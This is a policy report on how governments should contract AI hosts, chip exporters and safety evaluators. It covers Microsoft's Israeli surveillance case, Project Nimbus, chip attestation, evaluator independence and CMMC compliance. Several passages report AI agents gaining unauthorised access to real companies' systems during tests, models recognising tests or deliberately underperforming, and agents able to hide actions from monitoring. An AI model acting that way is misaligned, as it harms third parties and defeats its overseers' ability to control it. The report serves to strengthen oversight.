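Microsoft sells Israel's defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. After employees and the public raised concerns about the use of its technology in Gaza, the company reviewed the relationship with help from an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers, or see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

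On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the Guardian report, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

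Microsoft reviewed the Israeli defence ministry's use of its services without opening the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the investigators had used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He did not claim to know what the ministry's files contained. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that the preliminary findings indicated a breach of the terms of service, which is stronger than Microsoft's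 own wording.

The two reviews, four months apart, reached different results, most likely because the reviewers had a specific allegation to test the second time. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments. A large storage bill looks ordinary until someone explains what is being stored, so the records were useful for corroborating the allegation but had not alerted Microsoft to the problem beforehand.

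The military seems to have lost little. An Israeli official told CNN that the decision hadn't impaired its operations, according to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. It also records that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but the factual findings did not change.

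Microsoft promised improvements in five areas, including stricter review before it signs national security contracts, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and closer oversight of security clearances in some countries. The oversight of clearances may matter most. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in May 2026 that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after headquarters investigated whether the local office had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. If it had not been, people inside Microsoft knew things that the company's first review missed.

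Human Rights Watch (2025) called the cut-off an important first step and urged Microsoft to review all its business with Israeli authorities. That business continues, and JNS reported that the ministry would probably seek to renew key contracts on a smaller scale later in 2026.

Ganeeva (2026) concludes from the case in *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance* that even a company with elaborate AI principles has little influence over a military customer, and that its oversight after a sale depends largely on the contract. The cut-off is a partial counterexample, since Microsoft enforced its terms against a defence ministry. But its contract allowed it to do so, and another host was apparently available.

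### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may have given up that option. Since 2021, they have supplied the Israeli government and military with cloud and AI services under the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus. Its terms are known from three groups of documents, and only the first group is public.

| Documents | What they provide |
|---|---|
| A 63-page overview on Israel's public contracting portal | "Adjusted" terms of service replace the companies' own, and the government may use any service in the catalogue |
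| Google's internal papers, which journalists have seen | Google would have "very limited visibility" and couldn't restrict what the government moved to the cloud |
| Leaked finance ministry papers, including a final version of the contract | The companies can't suspend service even if Israel breaks their terms of use |

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes the overview. According to The Wire, The Guardian obtained the leaked papers and reported on them in October 2025 with +972 Magazine and Local Call. The evidence for the ban on suspension therefore depends on how The Guardian and its partners read a contract that nobody has published.

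However, *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, describes internal documents in which Israel accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable-use policy. Both accounts may be true, since the terms Google can enforce could be the adjusted ones, which the finance ministry calls confidential. A second internal paper obtained by The Intercept also suggests that Google understood its acceptable-use policy to prohibit things like viruses and illegal images, which a government was unlikely to post. If the leaked contract is the final one, it should count for more than papers Google wrote while negotiating, but outsiders cannot rule out an exception without the full text.

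Google says that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms and its acceptable-use policy, and that the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That description fits poorly with Google's own forecast, in documents seen by The New York Times, of $525 million in revenue from the defence ministry from 2021 to 2028 and $208 million from the rest of central government. Google's spokesperson declined to address the wording about adjusted terms, and Amazon declined to comment to the newspaper.

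Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy advising Google, had recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military and writing Google's AI principles into the contract. Google supplied the tools, and Israel did not accept the principles.

Other reported terms cover cases where a foreign court orders a host to hand over data and forbids it to tell the customer. The leaked papers reportedly require the companies to warn Israel anyway, through a coded payment. If they can't lawfully indicate which country is involved, they must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Guardian presented a legal opinion that this circumvents American and European law.

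The host's duties should be set in a statute, which a large buyer can't negotiate away. The host's home state could, for example, void any contract term that stops the host from suspending a use the state's courts have found unlawful, or that requires the host to reveal a sealed court order. The buyer's state may refuse to recognise that law, so the host could have to break either the contract or the law at home, but it would know about that risk before bidding.

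### What a host learns from its customer

A new dispute concerns Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* names a data centre near Tel Aviv as the destination. Amazon Web Services replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run. The military declined to comment on its contracts.

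That reply is probably accurate about the machines, but The Guardian also found that the department had told Amazon it wanted Rekognition for a facial recognition project. A host can learn a customer's purpose from a sales meeting or a request for technical help without opening the customer's files. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* adds that the findings don't establish a breach of Amazon's policies or unlawful use. Amazon's extra rules for Rekognition cover police investigations and don't expressly mention military intelligence. Its general AI policy forbids unlawful tracking, but the current version dates from January 2025, after the upload.

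Capacity records would hardly have helped with the 3.5 million photographs, which at 200 kilobytes each take up 700 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. Years of recorded phone calls take up far more space, so Microsoft had a storage bill worth examining. Requiring suppliers to record the customer's stated purpose would cover both cases and cost little.

### Compute for foreign governments

When a host or chipmaker supplies a foreign government, the state that licenses the export becomes a third party to the arrangement. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, two state-backed companies. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements, which the announcement described only in general terms.

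The department's Bureau of Industry and Security monitors such conditions. It can refuse later licences, fine exporters and bar a foreign company from receiving American technology. Those are strong penalties for a buyer that needs new chips every year or two. But the bureau can't enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi without the Emirati government's consent. The host country controls the building, but it may own the customer it would have to inspect.

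An American cloud company that runs a foreign data centre itself can give the US government more information than a chipmaker can. The cloud company keeps the capacity records and can switch off an account, whereas a chipmaker has only a record of delivery. Microsoft already operates this way in the United Arab Emirates. When it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and customer checks, which they had developed with the US and Emirati governments. The companies are the first to enforce that agreement, but the US government's control over licences gives G42 a reason to comply.

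These conditions mainly protect the exporting state. They are meant to keep chips and model weights away from China and other rivals. A buyer could meet every one of them and still use the chips to track its own citizens. A licence can add a human rights condition, but the exporting state would then have to observe how the chips are used, which is already a problem in an ordinary cloud and is harder across a border.

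Where data is stored also affects who can investigate its use. Microsoft's review traced Israeli data to the Netherlands, where Dutch and EU authorities had jurisdiction. According to Google's internal papers, Nimbus was under exclusive Israeli jurisdiction. A ministry has a good security reason to require domestic storage, but that requirement also puts the data outside foreign regulators' jurisdiction.

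### Metering and attestation in the chip

Some proposals would have the chip itself report how its owner uses it. The basic method is the one that confidential computing already uses:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
2. A verifier sends the chip a random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the number together with its identity, its firmware version and a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
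4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's list.

A meter would add a running count, such as hours of heavy use or calculations performed, to the signed message. The verifier could compare the total with what the owner had declared.

The same exchange can show how far away a chip might be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near Dubai, but a slow reply doesn't prove that somebody has moved it, because the network may be congested.

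By the start of 2026, the industry had built hardware attestation but not compulsory metering. Nvidia's recent data centre chips can sign statements about their hardware and firmware for confidential computing. In December 2025, Nvidia also described optional software for data centre operators to monitor their chips, including their location. The customer installs this software, so a government that wants to hide its chips can decline. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported advanced chips. Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches, arguing that attackers could exploit them, which is a reasonable worry for a ministry whose hospitals or police depend on the chips.

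A meter can't show what computing power is used for. Training a model to detect tumours can take the same number of calculations as training one to identify protesters. Attestation can prove that a chip loaded a particular model, but a general model uses the same software to summarise a tax file as it does a dissident's messages. Even the total amount of computation may reveal nothing about the purpose, as the example order illustrates.

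Suppose the host charges $3 per chip-hour. Its $6 million a year pays for 2 million chip-hours, or about 5,500 a day. The interior ministry's protest search covers 40,000 people. If the model processes 5,000 tokens (word fragments) about each person, the search takes 200 million tokens. A machine with eight chips that processes 10,000 tokens a second would finish in under six hours and use about 45 chip-hours. That is less than 1 percent of a normal day's use, too little to trigger any sensible alarm.

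Metering is better suited to detecting large events, such as an undeclared training run or the disappearance of thousands of exported chips, and a treaty or export licence could reasonably require it for that purpose. A ministry that wants to prevent misuse of an ordinary AI service should instead spend the money on keeping and checking usage records.

### Duties for the host in the example order

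The host in the example order runs an ordinary cloud. The integrator should pass these duties down to it:

- **Identity and purpose.** Record which unit of the ministry controls each account and what that unit says the account is for.
- **Usage.** Record chip-hours, storage and AI services by unit and data centre each day, and keep the records for three years.
- **Location.** Keep data and backups in the named data centres unless the ministry agrees to a move in writing.
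- **Access.** Log every occasion on which the host's staff open the ministry's systems, and send the ministry a copy.
- **Suspicion.** If staff learn of a use that the contract forbids, refer it to the judge under version B of the permitted-use terms.
- **Continuity.** Keep the service running until the judge decides, then disable only the accounts the decision covers and let the ministry retrieve its other data.

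The first four duties cost little, because the host already collects most of this information for billing and security, and an accredited assessor can check the records without reading the ministry's files. The duty to report suspicions needs more careful drafting. If the host may report only to the integrator, its complaint goes to a firm that stands to lose $22 million a year. The contract between the ministry and the integrator should allow the host to report directly to the judge, and the law should protect any employee who speaks up.

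The last duty takes away the power Microsoft used, and companies may object to that, but the delay is short. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after The Guardian's report, while version B gives the judge five working days. The judge can also order the ministry to open its files, which Microsoft wasn't willing to open on its own. If a complicated case takes longer, the contract could allow a temporary order freezing the disputed account.

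The host probably won't notice the protest search on the day it happens. If a newspaper reports the search a month later, the judge can use the host's records to identify the unit that ran the AI service that afternoon, then demand that unit's prompts. The host might learn earlier if the ministry asks the host's engineers to help connect the phone records to the model, because they would then know the purpose and have to report it.

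If the ministry instead buys its own chips and puts them in its basement, no host exists to perform these duties, so the contract must require the integrator to keep the usage records and give the judge access to them.

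## Setting duties for evaluators and other safety contractors

Governments hire evaluators to find out whether a model's safeguards work, which they can't learn from a host's records. The buyer can't easily check an evaluator's opinion, and the evaluator usually needs the cooperation of the firm it is judging. Most of the duties in the evaluator's contract should address these two problems.

### What governments buy

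The European Commission's AI Office divided its €9.08 million tender into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider social risks. Contractors on these lots model the risk, build tests for it and help the office monitor it. The sixth lot pays for software to test AI agents. EU procurement rules let the Commission reject a bidder whose conflicting professional interests could harm the bidder's work on the contract.

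Britain has a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK to research and test models' cyber skills and their ability to act without supervision. The government has also worked with METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose the data company Scale AI as its first outside evaluator in February 2025.

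AI developers use many of the same evaluators as governments. SecureBio, which works on the EU's lot for biological and related risks, also reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that it needs Anthropic's approval to publish what it finds. If SecureBio learned of a serious flaw at Anthropic, confidentiality might prevent it from telling the Commission. Anthropic also uses Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture builds systems for governments, so one part of the group could test a model that another part is paid to install.

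A ministry should ask evaluators bidding for a contract to list their current agreements with developers, including any confidentiality terms that would stop them from reporting a danger to the ministry. It shouldn't ban everyone who has worked with a developer, because few qualified evaluators would be left.

### Independence and disclosure

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The evaluator METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR uses them for research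 and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator could lose this support by publishing a harsh report, so disclosure rules should cover free access and computing power, valued at the price an ordinary customer would pay.

An evaluator's ownership can change after it is hired. Four months after the US institute chose Scale AI, Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of the company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of four assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An annual declaration of shareholdings would miss an offer like that. Evaluators should have to report, within a few days, any offer of purchase, investment or employment from a firm they test, whether or not they accept it.

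Former employees of developers are a harder case, because their experience helps them know where to look. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, spent three years at OpenAI. A ban of a year or two on testing a former employer is probably enough. The same ban should apply in the other direction, so that an evaluator can't write a favourable report and immediately join the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, but a ministry should set its own rules, because a developer may worry mainly about evaluators taking its secrets to a rival.

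The tested firm also shouldn't choose the people who test it. Transluce, another of the four assessors, needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends to OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are proper grounds for an objection, but in a government contract the developer should state its objection in writing and the ministry should decide whether to accept it.

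### Competence and safe testing

Evaluators often have too little time. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers admitted this, but a contractor that wants next year's contract might be less candid. Its report should therefore state how many days its staff spent on the work and which parts they left to AI.

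A well-staffed evaluator can still run a poor test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice Anthropic published in November 2026. Small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change scores, and a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the fifth message. Anthropic recommends testing longer conversations, checking AI graders against human experts, and recording the setup so others can repeat the test. A ministry could copy these recommendations into the contract almost word for word.

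A model may mislead even a careful evaluator by recognising a test and behaving better than usual, or by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. Evaluators therefore cannot honestly certify that a model is safe based on its test answers alone.

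Testing can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which it discovered in August while assembling material for METR.

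ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that Anthropic now asks evaluators to check that the test environment is isolated before they start, state the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, and monitor the model and its network traffic live. These should be standard terms for any test of hacking skills. Evaluators should also protect dangerous results, since a working method for defeating a safeguard is as useful to an attacker as to the developer. They should store any such method on isolated machines, send it only to named people and delete it on an agreed date.

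### Access that matches the claim

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The pilots OpenAI announced in November are much narrower. Six researchers from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

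The limits on assessors' contact with staff may matter most. A critic told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That would deter most employees with bad news from coming forward. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project, which could make their former colleagues more cautious.

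A narrow assessment is still useful if its readers know what it covered. thezvi points out that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. But a bidder might advertise its model as "independently assessed", and a busy procurement official might assume the assessment covered everything. The contract should name each claim the evaluator is to test and the access needed to test it.

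| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The service won't reveal personal records | Extensive queries to the exact version in use, with the ministry's settings |
| A new version is no weaker than the old one | Both versions, tested in the same way |
| The model doesn't behave better when tested | Its written reasoning, earlier training versions and records of real use |
| The developer follows its own safety procedures | Internal documents and messages, and private staff interviews |

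The integrator in the example order can arrange access for the first claim, and for the second if the developer keeps the old version available. A customer worth $10 million a year probably can't get a developer to grant the access in the last two rows. The ministry should then leave those claims out of the contract and look for an assessment of the developer as a whole. If the developer refuses access it had agreed to give, the evaluator should report the claim as untested and give the refusal as the reason.

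### Publishing bad results

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). OpenAI's assessors have somewhat weaker rights, but stronger ones than METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had in a pilot they ran at OpenAI that summer.

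| Arrangement | Freedom to publish | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Only with approval | Anything, by refusing approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic and METR, since October | No approval needed | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Whether the removal was justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Own conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | How the removal affects its conclusions |
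| OpenAI and Transluce | Own conclusions, but nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the removal meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood pilot | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing on their own authority |

Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, but not what the employee said. Transluce can at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

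Delay is easier to justify than removal, because publishing a security flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings among the company's principles. The METR and Redwood pilot ended on 11 August, and its public summary appeared on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

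The evaluator should tell a government customer about such a flaw in confidence within a day or two, not ten weeks later, even if publication has to wait for a repair. The delay in publication also needs a limit, perhaps 90 days, or the developer could postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

These arrangements allow unfavourable reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. But developers choose whom to invite back, and a formal right to publish doesn't protect an evaluator from losing access afterwards. The ministry can offer some protection by giving the evaluator a fixed term of several years and requiring the ministry's consent to any dismissal.

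### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR received later. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

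The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

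A ministry that read only the public report would have reached the same overall rating but trusted the monitoring too much. That could be a serious mistake if it was relying on the developer to notice an agent misbehaving in its systems. The reason for the rating also matters. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, the finding may not hold for its replacement, which can arrive after 30 days' notice under the GSA clause.

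METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed material from METR's work, which kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of how fast the company's progress was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

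That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a customer whose officials have security clearances. A ministry should require, as a condition of the order, that a few cleared officials can read the full assessment of any model it uses. If the developer refuses, the ministry should at least insist on a statement of whether the missing material affects the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement.

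### Who should pay the evaluator

The integrator in the example order pays the evaluator and decides whether to renew its contract, even though a bad report could make the integrator lose the whole order. The integrator can make a good report more likely without asking for a false result, either by hiring the evaluator known as the most lenient or by ordering a test of only the parts of the service that work well.

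The ministry could instead pay the integrator $38 million and use the remaining $2 million to hire the evaluator itself. The integrator would then have no hold over the fee, but the evaluator would have no contract with anyone who runs the service. The ministry must therefore require the integrator to give the evaluator access, and to put the same duty in its contracts with the developer and the host. The ministry isn't neutral either, since an official who championed the service may not want to hear six months later that it leaks personal records. The evaluator should therefore send each report to the ministry and the government's audit office on the same day.

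A pooled fee would separate the evaluator from both the buyer and the supplier. A percentage of each order would go into a fund, and an independent body would assign the evaluators. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work with repeat measurements, false reports fell sharply and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the safety of a model.

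A pool could save money too. Suppose ten ministries place orders like the example, all using the same model, and each spends $1.2 million testing the model and $800,000 testing its own application. They spend $20 million in total, $12 million of it on ten versions of much the same test. A 3 percent levy on the ten $40 million orders would raise $12 million, enough for all ten application tests and one thorough $4 million test of the model, more than three times what any ministry spends on it now. But a mistake in the shared test would affect all ten ministries, so the fund should change evaluators every few years.

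A single ministry can't create a pool, so it should pay the evaluator directly and join a pool if one appears. If it has already signed a contract under which the integrator pays, it can still ask for a fixed fee, a say in what the evaluator tests and a copy of each report when the integrator receives it.

### When an assessment is negligent

Suppose the developer releases a new version of its model, and the evaluator reports that it protects personal records as well as the old one. A month later, a journalist extracts hundreds of records by asking for them gradually over five messages. The evaluator had tested only single questions, which would be hard to defend by late 2026 because Anthropic and others had publicly warned that such tests miss this kind of failure.

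The evaluator would have a better defence if it had run long conversations and the model had recognised the test and behaved unusually well. Liability should depend on whether the evaluator worked as a competent specialist would have at the time, and whether it honestly reported the limits of its method. Evaluators could not insure against a duty to be right, and they would respond by qualifying their reports so heavily that the ministry would learn nothing from them.

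If the integrator hired the evaluator, the ministry may have no claim at all. English and American courts are reluctant to let an outsider recover purely financial loss caused by a careless report, unless the writer knew that this particular outsider would rely on it. The evaluator's contract with the integrator may also exclude such claims. The ministry should therefore get a short signed promise directly from the evaluator, as the buyer of a building often does from the architect:

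> *The Evaluator shall carry out each assessment with the skill and care of a competent specialist in AI testing. If it does not, it shall repeat the assessment at its own cost and compensate the Ministry for resulting loss, up to $6 million a year. This limit does not apply if the Evaluator knowingly conceals or misstates a result. The Evaluator does not guarantee that the Service is safe.*

The evaluator's liability is limited to three times its yearly fee, because many small evaluators and nonprofits couldn't bid without a limit. If the fee were $2 million and the leak cost the ministry $10 million, the evaluator would owe at most $6 million, and the ministry would have to recover the other $4 million from the integrator. The integrator promised a working service and should still be liable if the evaluator tested it badly.

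Damage to third parties during a test needs separate rules, because a hospital whose systems the model breaks into hasn't agreed to any limit on liability. The evaluator should carry insurance for such claims and pay if its configuration error caused the break-in. The developer should share the cost if it supplied a model with its safeguards switched off and didn't check the test environment. Anthropic has acknowledged that it shouldn't have relied on a single layer of protection.

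An evaluator also needs protection from the firms it criticises. A developer could sue for breach of confidence over a damaging report, and a small nonprofit might withdraw the report because it couldn't afford to defend itself. The ministry should require the developer and the integrator to waive such claims over anything the evaluator reports honestly to the government, and should pay the evaluator's legal costs if they sue anyway.

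## Checking compliance, with and without an independent body

An evaluator's tests cover the model, but somebody also has to check that the host keeps its access logs, that the integrator reports new models on time and that the evaluator ran the tests it billed for. A government can leave these checks to the suppliers, do them itself, rely on accredited private assessors or create a public inspectorate.

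| Arrangement | Who checks | What they see | Who pays | Who can overrule a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The supplier | Everything, though the buyer sees only a summary | The supplier | The supplier's managers, before they sign |
| Testing by the buyer | The agency | The service, plus whatever the contract opens to it | The agency | The agency's leaders |
| Accredited assessor | A private firm | The systems within an agreed scope | Usually the supplier | An appeal body, or a buyer that waives the requirement |
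| Public inspectorate | Officials | Whatever a statute or treaty opens to them | Taxpayers or member states | A court, or a board of member states |

An independent verification body is an organisation that checks compliance without being controlled by the supplier or the buying agency. A public inspectorate can meet this definition. A private assessor formally meets it too, but the supplier usually chooses the assessor and decides whether to rehire it.

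### Self-scored security at the Pentagon

Self-attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it complies, with no outside check. The best evidence on how well it works comes from cybersecurity. Pentagon contracts require firms that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. For years hardly anyone checked whether they did. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a firm's security before awarding a contract.

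From late 2020, firms had to score their own compliance. Under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a contractor could email the Pentagon a summary score, and government assessors would examine selected firms more closely. Scores run from -203 to 110. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, according to the Department of Justice. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the firm that its score was actually -142. The firm did not update the score it had reported until June 2023, after investigators had served it with a subpoena.

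MORSECORP may be an extreme case, but the government's own assessments also found widespread failure. PubKGroup reports that, according to an official, only 25 percent of the companies assessed over several years met the NIST requirements. The Pentagon's contract management agency probably didn't pick those companies at random, so the rate for the whole industry could be higher or lower.

Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports on a survey of US defense contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. Self-reported scores reached a record high in 2026, but only 65 percent of contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89 percent a year earlier.

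A firm can overstate its score without meaning to lie. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the Pentagon's private assessors, admits that its own self-assessment lacked rigour. It says this is because security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor performance. The organisation has a stake in outside assessment, but the explanation is plausible and would apply equally to a developer's safety team. A signed statement is still worth requiring, because it costs little and gives the government grounds to sue over a lie, but it shouldn't be the only evidence for anything that matters.

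### Outside assessment under CMMC

In 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to verify that contractors met cybersecurity requirements. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the programme's three levels, which depend on the information a firm handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
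| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm or, if the information is defence-related, a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

Cybersecurity self-assessments became a condition of new Pentagon contracts in November 2025. Assessments by outside firms were to follow on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that it did so mainly because more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment and only about 100 firms could provide one. Since assessments run on a three-year cycle, each firm would have had to complete more than 300 a year.

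The Cyber AB says that private assessors have certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025 and that there will be enough assessors by the end of 2028. The number of certified individual assessors grew from 633 in December 2025, by GAO's count, to over 1,100 the following August, by The Cyber AB's. But GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials intended to rely on waivers, which would have let firms through without an assessment.

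Cost was the other complaint. The Pentagon had estimated $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration's figures, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), are far higher: about $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The SBA's figures appear to include the security work as well as the assessment. If so, outside assessment raises the total by about half, but most of the money still goes on requirements that the firm's contract already imposed. A firm that saves much more than the difference between the two figures without the outside check may not have been meeting those requirements.

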